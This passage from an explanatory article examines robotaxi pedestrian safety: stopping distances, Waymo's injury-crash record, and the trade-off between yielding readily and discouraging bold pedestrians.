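The belief that a robotaxi always stops is also wrong, because it can't stop in time for someone who steps out too close to it. A robotaxi travelling at 30 km/h that takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 7.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of it, it will still be doing about 21 km/h when it reaches her. No software can eliminate the stopping distance, but a careful system can slow down earlier when someone near the kerb looks likely to step out.

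Waymo's crash record comes from streets where most people still leave cars some room. If pedestrians grew bolder, the record could worsen without any change in the software. The robotaxis have 93% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so pedestrians' behaviour would have to make such crashes about 14 times as frequent to erase that advantage. But someone who steps out 5 metres in front of robotaxis is in danger every time, however low the average risk is.

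Carmakers could make the cars give way less readily. A car that always gives way would be slow, which Hulse considers impractical for a service meant to get people to a train station. Şahin and colleagues describe a proposal by other researchers that cars should sometimes intrude on pedestrians' space enough to be unpleasant, without a serious risk of a crash. That would discourage people from stepping in front of cars, but it would also frighten those who had done nothing wrong. Jayaraman and colleagues found that people trusted cars less when they thought the cars were driving aggressively, so restraining a few bold pedestrians this way would lower the trust of cautious ones.
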